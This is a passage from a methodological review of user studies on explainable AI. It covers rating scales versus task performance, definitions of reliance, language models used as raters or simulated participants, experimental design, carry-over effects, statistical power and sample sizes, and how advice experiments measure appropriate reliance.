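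The wording of the questions matters. Two of the three statements about the assistant were about enjoying it or enjoying working with it, and only one mentioned its explanations. Another three statements were about whether the explanations had helped. The researchers could not establish either that the groups differed in their ratings of these three or that they were equivalent, but people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Satisfaction with the practice section had a correlation of −0.39 with error. So some of the ratings did carry information about performance, although people who did well may simply have thought better of everything they had used.

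Both experiments support the claim that ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They don't support the claim that any explanation will please people, because the researchers expected empty explanations to be more satisfying than none and neither experiment showed this. Participants also worked alone when they applied what they had learned, so the experiments are closer to tutoring than to teamwork.

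### One word for several measurements

When a paper reports that explanations improved trust, the result may be a questionnaire score or a count of how often people followed the AI. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and want researchers to keep them separate. For example, an analyst may distrust a fraud-detection model but follow it anyway because she has 200 payments to clear by noon. Whether her reliance is appropriate depends on whether the model was right.

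Even researchers who measure behaviour disagree about what to count. Ten of the 22 experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the AI's advice with the person's final decision. Another ten used the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which also includes the person's judgement before seeing the advice and counts only cases where that judgement differed from the AI's. The remaining two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The table gives the label for five of the eight possible cases under each view.

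| Person's first judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
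| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The second row is the most confusing because most researchers use "over-reliance" only for following bad advice. In the dominance view, an analyst who corrects her own mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance".

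The difference in the last row probably affects results the most. Suppose the analyst and the fraud model agree from the start, and are both right, on 70 payments in 100. Under the traditional view, all 70 count as appropriate reliance, while the appropriateness view excludes them because agreement doesn't show whether she considered the advice. She could score well on one measure and badly on the other, so two experiments that both report "appropriate reliance" may not be comparable.

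### The case for keeping ratings

People's feelings about a system still affect whether they use it. Schuff and colleagues compare this to a study of university teaching by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. That feeling could turn students against the better method, and the researchers would have missed the problem if they had only set a test. Analysts could likewise resist an explanation that improves their decisions but leaves them feeling confused. Ratings can also be related to performance. In a review of software usability research, Nielsen and Levy found that the two generally rise together, despite clear exceptions.

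Better questions might make ratings more informative. Schuff and colleagues built a scale for perceived predictability, or how well people feel they can predict a system. They cut 60 candidate statements to 12 with the help of comments from six experts and 25 members of the public. They then had 200 people rate a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes, and kept six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The ratings varied with how predictable the researchers had made the program, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people.

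A second experiment tried the scale on a working program that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. Another 200 people studied 20 of its outputs and then predicted its verdicts on new sentences. Some saw each word's importance as a heat map, some as a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. People rated the program as more predictable with heat maps than with bar charts, although both showed the same information. The format made no significant difference to how well they predicted the program's verdicts. For two more groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. These groups' predictions were much worse, but their ratings were not significantly lower.

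So a carefully validated scale did not detect that a program had become partly random. Schuff and colleagues again suspect the illusion of explanatory depth. People had only the examples to rely on with coloured shapes, but with restaurant reviews they could use their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistake that for knowledge of the program.

The raw correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. In a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for other ratings, people who felt more able to predict the program did moderately better, and people who trusted it more did worse. But the adjustment included a similar questionnaire whose scores correlated at 0.86 with the new scale's. When two measures overlap that much, a link missing from the raw correlation needs to be confirmed with new participants.

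### Language models as judges

Some researchers now propose collecting the ratings from language models, which are cheap and can rate explanations thousands of times. In *XAI-ARENA*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including LIME and SHAP, on eight qualities such as clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The model answered in four roles, from machine learning developer to end user with no technical background, and produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

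To check the model's ratings against human opinion, the researchers had 48 people rate six explanations. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.69, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. That is fairly strong agreement, but all six explanations concerned a single case from a telephone company's records of customers who might leave.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings did worse against a technical test. For LIME and SHAP, the researchers ran a form of the deletion test in which a higher score is better. The rank correlation between the scores and the ratings was −0.13, so explanations that had found the important features did not get higher ratings. GPT-5.4 could not examine the explained model, but its prompt named the explanation method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its ratings. The ratings may therefore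 reflect the methods' reputations. They did agree with measures of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect SHAP generally scoring higher than LIME on both the ratings and the stability measures.

A language model that reproduces human ratings also reproduces their flaws. If people rate empty and useful explanations alike, a model that imitates them perfectly will too, and an imperfect imitation adds further error. If the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, and people's ratings have a correlation of 0.39 with performance (the strongest link in the Social Security experiment), then based on those two figures alone, the correlation between the model's ratings and performance could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Researchers would have to check the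 model's ratings against performance directly.

### Language models as participants

Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models adapted versions of the tasks from five published human studies and tested whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. Three of the five studies measured performance rather than ratings.

| What people did in the original study | Outcome | Average rank correlation |
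|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals edited a model's training data | Accuracy of the retrained model | 0.57 |
| Novices learned to predict blood alcohol limits | Accuracy on new cases | 0.71 |
| Novices judged people's incomes with AI advice | Accuracy of decisions | 0.67 |
| Rejected loan applicants in an imagined scenario considered changes | Rated willingness to act | 0.51 |
| Film viewers considered recommendations | Rated likelihood of watching | 0.76 |

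The overall average correlation was 0.65. But each of the three performance studies compared only three conditions, which makes a positive correlation easy to get, because half of the six possible orders correlate positively with any given one. A correlation of 0.5 means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places, which may be enough to recommend the wrong explanation. Only 4 of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly in the income task, and 8 did in the blood alcohol task.

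The human results may not be a reliable standard either. In the blood alcohol study, the three groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, close enough that a repeat with new people might produce a different order. Kenny and colleagues treated the human order as fixed when they calculated their margins of error, so the margins don't include this uncertainty. They also based the result for advice on the income task alone. They moved a second task, classifying short biographies, to an appendix because the language models already did it so well without advice that explanations could improve their performance only slightly.

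Running more simulations does not remove these problems. About 100 runs were enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orderings that each model produced with its full data, but a model's orderings can be consistent and still differ from people's.

Simulated participants may also differ from people in how much attention they pay. According to Buçinca and colleagues, ratings reversed between their two tasks because people making real decisions could ignore explanations that took effort to read. A language model receives the whole explanation in its prompt and has no other work to do, so it may behave more like someone in a proxy task. None of the five human studies had people working beside an AI that was itself acting, which is when people have the least attention to spare. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulation to compare clearly different types of explanation and draw up a shortlist,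 which researchers can then test with people.

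## Should each participant see every condition, and how many participants are enough?

Once researchers have chosen which explanations to test, they must decide which participants see each one. Suppose the bank wants to know whether status messages from its account-freezing agent help analysts clear a queue of cases faster. It could give the messages to only half the analysts (between-subjects), or have every analyst clear one queue with the messages and another without them (within-subjects).

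Researchers who study teams have good reasons to choose the within-subjects design. Participants have to learn the task, the controls and the AI's habits before they produce useful data, so a second round with the same person takes much less time than a first round with someone new. Skill also varies widely. An experienced analyst might clear the queue in half the time a new one needs, and if one group happens to include more of the experienced analysts, it will look better whatever messages it gets. When every analyst does both rounds, the researchers can compare each analyst's results across the two. The Minecraft experiment, which Rong and colleagues list under both within-subjects and mixed designs, had the same problem of long sessions and uneven skill.

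### What a paired comparison saves

The saving depends on how similar each person's two scores are. Let d be the effect size for two separate groups, σ the standard deviation of scores in each condition, and r the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. The differences between each person's two scores then have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). Dividing the average difference by this figure instead of σ gives the effect size for a paired comparison:

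d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the square root equals 1 and d_z is the same as d. When r is 0.8, a d of 0.5 becomes a d_z of about 0.79. People who are fast in one round are then nearly always fast in the other, so comparing each person's two rounds removes most of the variation in skill.

An experiment's power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% significance threshold and a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. The table shows roughly how many people are needed to reach that power when d is 0.5.

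| Design | Correlation r | People | Rounds of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | – | 128 | 128 |
| Within-subjects | 0 | 65 | 130 |
| Within-subjects | 0.5 | 34 | 68 |
| Within-subjects | 0.8 | 15 | 30 |

If participants' scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated, a within-subjects design needs half as many people but the same number of task sessions, since each person does the task twice. A positive correlation reduces the number of sessions too, but researchers rarely know the correlation in advance. If a pilot with ten people found r = 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Explanations can also lower the correlation. For example, if status messages speed up new analysts and distract experienced ones, an analyst's time without the messages predicts her time with them less well.

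The number of participants needed also depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. For a small effect of 0.2, the between-subjects experiment would need about 788 people, and the paired one about 199 at r = 0.5.

### Practice cancels, but learning may not

The drawback of the within-subjects design is the carry-over effect. Suppose a queue takes an analyst 20 minutes without help. Practice saves her 2 minutes in the second round, and the status messages save 3. Because she also learns from the messages how the agent behaves, she still saves 2 of those 3 minutes after the researchers remove them. The researchers counterbalance the order, so half the analysts start with the messages and half without.

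| Order | First round | Second round | Apparent benefit of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without, then with | 20 | 20 − 2 − 3 = 15 | 5 |
| With, then without | 20 − 3 = 17 | 20 − 2 − 2 = 16 | −1 |

The average benefit is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 minutes, although the messages really save 3. The lasting effect of the messages helps only the condition without them, so counterbalancing cannot cancel it, and the measured benefit is too small by half of that effect. Counterbalancing does cancel the effect of practice, which helps whichever condition comes second, because each condition comes second equally often. If only practice had carried over, the analysts who started with the messages would have taken 18 minutes in their second round. The two orders would then have shown benefits of 5 and 1 minutes, which average to the correct 3.

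It also loses power. A 3-minute benefit with a d of 0.5 implies a standard deviation of 6 minutes. At r = 0.5, the researchers would need about 73 people instead of 34 to detect the remaining 2-minute benefit. Those 73 people would do 146 rounds of the task, more than the between-subjects experiment would have needed.

In a within-subjects experiment, participants who see an explanation first can carry what they learned into the condition without one. Researchers testing two drugs on the same patient can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but researchers testing explanations can't make an analyst forget what one taught her. On the usual theory, good explanations work by improving people's mental models, so the ones that teach the most will also carry over the most, and the experiment is likely to underestimate their benefit the most. The problem should be much smaller for a message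 that is useful only while it is on the screen, such as "checking the recipient".

There is some evidence that this learning carries over to other domains. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran experiments in which people saw explanations based on the features an AI had used. In one of them, experts from the real estate industry estimated listing prices for real German apartments. The explanations changed how people weighed the available information and altered their mental models, and these changes affected their behaviour in related but different domains. If learning can carry over to another domain, it probably also carries over between two rounds of the same task.

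Bauer and colleagues also found that people tended to adjust their mental models in ways that confirmed what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and build up. Carry-over can therefore also bias a result in the other direction. If analysts misread an explanation and work more slowly after it is removed, the round without it will look worse than it should, which makes the explanation seem more helpful than it is.

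### Ratings, guesses and tiredness

People's ratings depend partly on what they have just seen. An analyst who has only ever used the agent without messages may find it clear, but if she uses it with messages first, she may find the plain version frustrating. This contrast can make the gap in ratings wider in a within-subjects experiment than in one where each person sees only one version. The effect matters less if the bank wants to know which of two versions its staff would choose, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to how staff would feel about a version if it were the only one they had.

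Testing people between rounds can change their ratings too. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues found in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) that people feel they understand an AI less after a test. If every round ends with a test, participants will rate the second explanation after finding out how little they understood the first.

Participants who see both versions can also easily work out what the experiment is about. They may try harder with the explanation, or rate it more favorably, because they think the researchers want it to succeed. Researchers can accidentally make this worse through their wording or manner, and Rong and colleagues recommend using a script with explicit instructions. However, a script cannot hide the difference between two versions, and a participant who sees only one has fewer clues to the experiment's purpose.

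Tiredness has the opposite effect to practice, making people perform worse in the second round. Counterbalancing cancels this effect if both conditions are equally tiring. But explanations take effort to read, so people who start with them may reach the second round more tired than people who start without them.

### Early impressions of the AI

An AI's early successes and failures can also affect how people treat it later. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), university students checked whether kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards." They used a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions such as washing a carrot. A neural network labelled each frame, and a second, probabilistic model cleaned up the labels and produced the explanations. Four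 of the rules involved things the AI recognised well, four involved things it recognised badly, and one was an attention check, which six of the 116 students failed.

Of the 110 students who remained, 57 saw the AI's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group saw explanations. Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. The difference was about half a standard deviation, as large as the effect in the power calculation above, and came purely from the order of the rules. The students who saw the weaknesses first also underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at, and reported using the explanations less.

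Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes. They also didn't help students predict whether the tool would match particular images to a search. Students guessed correctly 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% by chance, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their guesses.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes led students to rely on the AI too much. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the students' mistakes and self-reported use of the explanations, and did not report how often students accepted a wrong search result. Their finding still matters for within-subjects experiments, because if an AI happens to make most of its mistakes in the first round, people may treat it differently in the second, whatever explanation they see.

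Later work found much weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) recruited 713 people online for two experiments with a simulated AI. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed where the AI had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the AI's box that the participant's box covered.

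In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of 40 images for every group, but its errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. The order affected how often participants agreed with the AI only on difficult images with a wrong box. Agreement on those images averaged 19% in the group that saw most of the errors early and 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, the AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in an opening session, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the AI was supposedly being updated, and everyone completed the same second session. Agreement in that session was 63%, 62% and 61%, and the AI's accuracy in the opening session had no significant effect on it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly by order in either experiment.

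Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, researchers could reduce carry-over by telling participants that each condition uses a new system. But the result is about expectations of accuracy, and these participants could look for the face themselves and had little to learn about how the AI worked. An analyst who hears that the bank's agent has been updated would still remember what its messages had taught her, and would probably try applying her old understanding of it before forming a new one.

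### Ways to limit carry-over

Giving participants different cases in each round stops them from repeating answers they remember. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared two ways of questioning an AI that predicts heart disease, a dashboard of charts and a chat assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both gave access to the same decision tree and explanation methods. Each participant answered six questions with each interface, and the two sets had similar questions about different patients. The researchers also varied which interface came first.

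These parallel sets protect against memory for particular answers, but participants could still use what they had learned about the decision tree from the chat when they moved to the dashboard. Each set was also always used with the same interface. When asked which feature had contributed most to patient 39's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, they were asked about patient 55, and all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The interface was probably at fault, since the dashboard shows both kinds of importance side by side and two participants said they found this confusing. But patient 55 may have been a harder case. Swapping the sets for half the participants would have let the researchers separate the two explanations.

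Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest attempts to earn the payment. The remaining five could not be split evenly between the two orders of seeing the interfaces. Even if all five had preferred the same interface, a simple two-sided test of their preferences would have given a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers sensibly made no statistical claims.

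Researchers can also check for carry-over by comparing the two orders. In the status-message example, analysts who start without the messages take 35 minutes over both rounds, and those who start with them take 33. The 2-minute difference is the carry-over. But this test compares different people, so it brings back the variation in skill that the within-subjects design removed. With 34 analysts and r = 0.5, it would detect the carry-over less than one time in ten. A higher correlation between rounds makes the test even weaker, because the totals vary more when the same people are slow in both rounds. An experiment that reports "no significant order effect" may therefore still have a serious one.

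Researchers can also analyse the first round alone, which carry-over cannot affect. In the example, this gives the right answer, 20 − 17 = 3 minutes. But it turns the experiment into a between-subjects one with 17 people in each group, which would detect a benefit of that size only about 30% of the time. The first round is more useful as a check on the full result. If the estimated benefit is much larger in the first round than in both rounds together, carry-over is a likely reason. Researchers should say beforehand which analysis is the main one, or they may be tempted to report whichever looks better.

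A mixed design prevents the problem in the comparison most at risk by using separate groups for it. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment by Dominguez and colleagues in which one group saw several types of explanation and another saw none. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues used a similar design. The baseline is sound because the group without explanations has not learned from them, but in the other group, one type of explanation can still influence how people respond to the next.

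A common way to order the conditions is a Latin square, in which every condition appears once in every position. For three conditions, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB. This balances the effects of practice and tiredness, but B always comes right after A unless it comes first. If A teaches people something useful, it will help them with B in both of the orders where B follows A. Using all six possible orders fixes this, as long as there are enough participants to fill them.

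When an explanation is meant to teach people how an AI behaves, using a separate group for each condition is usually worth the extra recruiting. A within-subjects comparison is easier to defend when a display helps only in the moment, or when researchers want participants to compare two versions directly.

### How many people take part

Most researchers who test explanations use a separate group of participants for each condition. In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, slightly more than 55% of user studies had a between-subjects design, about 30% had a within-subjects design, and about 15% had a mix of the two. Within-subjects designs were especially common when participants needed rare expertise, as in one experiment with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

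An older review, *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), found the two main designs about equally common. Its August 2016 search covered papers on systems that give advice, including recommender systems and the older expert systems. Among the user studies that reported a sample size, 20 were between-subjects, with a median of 98 people, and 21 were within-subjects, with a median of 40. The averages were much closer, at 106 and 113, because a few within-subjects studies were very large.

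For an effect of 0.5, two groups of 49 give a power of about 69%. A paired comparison with 40 people gives about 87% if r is 0.5 and there are no carryover effects. On those assumptions, the typical within-subjects study was more likely to detect an effect of that size, with fewer than half as many participants. Many experiments also divide their participants among more than two conditions. Nunes and Jannach mention one that spread 116 people over eight versions of a system, or 14 or 15 per version. Comparing two groups of that size would give a power of about 25%.

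Testing how factors combine requires even larger samples. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the effect of order depended on how difficult the image was and whether the AI's box was right. They simulated their experiment many times before running it and found that they needed at least 330 people, each judging 40 images, for a power of 82%. Fewer people making more judgements each would not have been an equivalent sample, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Their analysis allowed for this by giving each participant and each image its own baseline.

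Large experiments carry the opposite risk, that a trivial difference will be statistically significant. In the researchers' second experiment, people's own boxes averaged 68%, 69% or 70% accuracy, depending on the group, when the AI's box was wrong. These differences, together with equally small ones when the AI's box was correct, produced a significant effect of order. The researchers warned that the effect might be noise, and it would hardly matter in practice even if it were real.

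Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size, and Suh and colleagues found that some do not even report it. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022, and 88.2% gave no justification for their sample size. Besides power calculations, Peters and Carman accepted even a rule of thumb, the size of earlier studies or a limited budget as a justification. Small exploratory studies may not need a power calculation, but only 5% of the papers were presented as preliminary or exploratory. The 26 papers with a justification tended to have larger samples.

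Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers made at least one claim about people or users in general, which they called an unrestricted conclusion. This figure needs more caution, because a single sentence in the present tense could be enough for a paper to be counted. For example, they classified "People prefer item-centric" explanations as unrestricted and offered "Participants preferred" as a restricted version. The second wording is more careful but rests on the same evidence, so the count is better evidence of how researchers write than of how many of their conclusions are false.

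They also argue that if the broad claims were justified, the papers making them should have had larger samples. Among 126 quantitative papers, the relationship between breadth of claims and sample size was not quite significant (p = 0.061). It became significant (p = 0.027) when they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review, so their data do not settle whether the two are related.

### Who the participants stand in for

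A large sample doesn't make a result apply to people who differ from the participants in relevant ways. In Peters and Carman's collection, 69.1% of the studies were aimed only at lay users, and about a tenth at groups that included experts in the subject, such as doctors or lawyers. Students and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) are reasonable participants when the question concerns an ability most people share, such as adding up eight features of an apartment, but they are poor substitutes for operators when the answer depends on knowledge of the job.

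Experience can change how people react to an AI's mistakes. Nourani and colleagues chose cooking videos so that students would need no training, but they also describe an earlier experiment in which only some participants knew the subject. When the AI made mistakes early on, those participants had significantly lower trust, while the novices adjusted their trust to what they saw. An experiment with only students would have missed this difference. The five people who tried the two heart disease interfaces found the chat easier to use as a group, but the one with the most clinical experience rated both interfaces equally on every question. One person is weak evidence, but the bank would be unwise to assume that its senior analysts and trainees want the same things.

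Researchers also cannot assume that experts will be more careful. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that over-reliance occurs among experts too, and cites one study in which people with and without AI expertise both placed unwarranted faith in numbers.

Familiarity with AI matters among lay users too. Rong and colleagues advise against testing explanations of loan decisions only on computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work. Crowdworkers may have the same background without the researchers knowing it. Peters and Carman reviewed 152 studies of lay users and found no sign in 107 of them that researchers had asked about technical experience. In 84 of those 107, the researchers still drew unrestricted conclusions.

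Recruiting operators is the obvious solution, but experts are scarce and expensive. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources in which most studies of experts had only five to ten of them. With ten people, a paired comparison has about 60% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations if scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.8, and about 30% if they correlate at 0.5. Larger samples are possible, and Barbu and colleagues mention experiments with 63 surgeons and physicians and with 223 dermatologists. Researchers who can reach only a few operators can run the same task with a larger group of novices and check whether the two groups' results point in the same direction, although with so few experts, only large differences between the groups will be detectable.

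Researchers who recruit people with varied experience often want to know who benefited most from explanations, but the answer can mislead them if they choose the groups after seeing the data. If explanations have no effect, a researcher who tests five independent subgroups at the 5% threshold has a 23% chance of finding a significant result in at least one. Moving the line between "novice" and "expert" until a pattern appears raises that chance further. Rong and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and rules for excluding data before collecting data. Researchers can define the subgroups in the same document.

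Comparing novices and experts separately can mislead researchers even when they planned the split in advance. Suppose explanations help both groups equally, with an effect of 0.5 and r = 0.5, and the researchers divide 34 people into two groups of 17. Each group then has about an even chance of showing a significant benefit. In roughly half of such experiments, only one group will show it, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that explanations help only that group. To support a claim like the Minecraft experiment's, that explanations affected novices and experts differently, researchers need to test the difference between the two groups' benefits directly. If explanations helped novices by half a standard deviation and experts not at all, a within-subjects experiment would need about 128 people to detect that difference with 80% power, as many as the simple between-subjects comparison.

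## Do explanations help people judge when to follow an AI's advice?

When the bank's AI flags a payment, an analyst can follow the advice or overrule it. A useful explanation would make her more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. Researchers test for this with advice experiments.

### The steps of an advice experiment

Participants work through a series of cases, and each case has up to four steps:

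1. The participant sees the case, such as a payment or a hotel review.
2. In many experiments, the participant gives a first answer.
3. The AI recommends an answer. Depending on the condition, the participant also sees an explanation.
4. The participant gives a final answer.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used all four steps. Its 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that was 86% accurate. Half the participants saw only its prediction, and the rest also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted with LIME. After two practice reviews, everyone judged 16 more, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The researchers chose these 16 so that the AI was wrong on half.

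Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed someone's mind or merely matched it. But answering first may also change how people behave. They have already studied the case and have a view to compare with the AI's, which they may be reluctant to give up. If they see the advice first, they may anchor on it, starting from the AI's answer and adjusting too little. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a bad estimate, but not when they had to give their own estimate first.

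Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an algorithm's advice by asking them to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's recommendation at once and others made their own prediction first, and the two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the groups' best achievable scores differed, so similar accuracy may hide a difference in how well they used the advice. The question matters outside the laboratory because an analyst reviewing a queue of flagged payments sees the AI's opinion before forming her own.

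### Formulas for reliance

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. For their appropriateness view, which counts only disagreements, Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

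Suppose the AI correctly contradicts the analyst on 20 payments and she switches to its answer on 12 of them. Her RAIR is 60%. If it wrongly contradicts her on 10 and she keeps her answer on 7, her RSR is 70%. An analyst who switched on a random 40% of disagreements would have, on average, a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%. The two would average a total of 100% whatever share she picked, so only a sum above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad.

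Many experiments report only how often people accept correct and wrong advice. If the AI is right on a share p of the cases, and people accept a share a of its correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice, then in a task with two possible answers

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

The table uses invented figures in which an explanation makes people 10 points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong.

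| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Team accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 75% | 55% | 69% | 60% |
| With explanation | 85% | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Everything accepted | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

With the better AI, the explanation raises the team's accuracy by 6 points without making people better at judging the advice. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice is still 20 points, and accuracy rises only because people accept more advice and most of it is right. Accepting all of it would raise accuracy even more. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation doesn't improve accuracy, because people accept one more piece of bad advice for every extra piece of good advice.

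### More agreement or better judgement?

In the hotel review experiment, RAIR was 29.6% for people who saw only the verdict and 38.9% for those who also saw the highlighted words, a difference right at the threshold of significance. RSR was 71.9% without the highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. This is not convincing, because the margin of error on the change in RSR was about 8 points either way, so the true fall could have been as large as the rise in RAIR.

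Their accuracy results are better evidence. The AI was wrong on half the reviews, so following it more often could not have raised scores by itself. People who saw the highlights gained 2.5 points over their first answers, while people who saw only the verdict lost 1.6, a significant difference. The sum of the two ratios also rose, from 101% to 108%. So the explanations probably improved people's judgement a little. But the group with explanations had started from a slightly lower score, and the two groups' final scores of 56.3% and 53.9%, neither much better than guessing, did not differ significantly.

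Later experiments offer less support. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off. With example-based explanations, people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one more often (a higher RAIR) than with feature-based explanations. But they kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong less often (a lower RSR) than with no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1% to 24.6%.

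*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that bases its advice on several kinds of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers warn against taking the overall gain as a sign that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

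### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that experiments with positive results tended to use an AI much more accurate than its users. In one, people alone classified 51% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. In all eight experiments they compared, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together.

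They therefore ran new experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews, while people working alone in pilot studies were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

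The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and assigned each to one condition, with around 100 per condition.

| Condition | What participants saw besides the case |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence |
| Top answer explained | The same, with reasons for the AI's answer |
| Top two explained | The same, with reasons for its second choice as well |
| Adaptive | Reasons for the top answer if the AI was confident, and for the top two if it was not |

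For the reviews, LIME highlighted words as explanations, and an extra adaptive group saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so a researcher wrote them with the help of a test preparation book. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy. For the reviews, the largest bonuses required at least 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

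Every group with AI advice did better on average than both the AI alone and people alone. On the beer reviews, unassisted participants averaged 82%, those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the top answer averaged 88%. No type of explanation was significantly better than confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Because the groups were large and the scores varied little, a true gain of more than about one point from explaining the top answer is unlikely on the beer reviews.

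For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

The comparable accuracy of people and the AI mattered because it meant teams couldn't improve much just by agreeing with the AI more often. When people score 51% alone and the AI scores 87%, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree will raise the team's score. On the beer reviews, always agreeing with the AI would have lowered the team's score from 89% to 84%. To raise the score much, an explanation had to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

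Confidence scores already gave people some help in judging when to follow the AI. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made one mistake on the 25 where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. Explanations might look more useful if they were compared with recommendations alone, but most AI systems can show a confidence score much more easily than an explanation.

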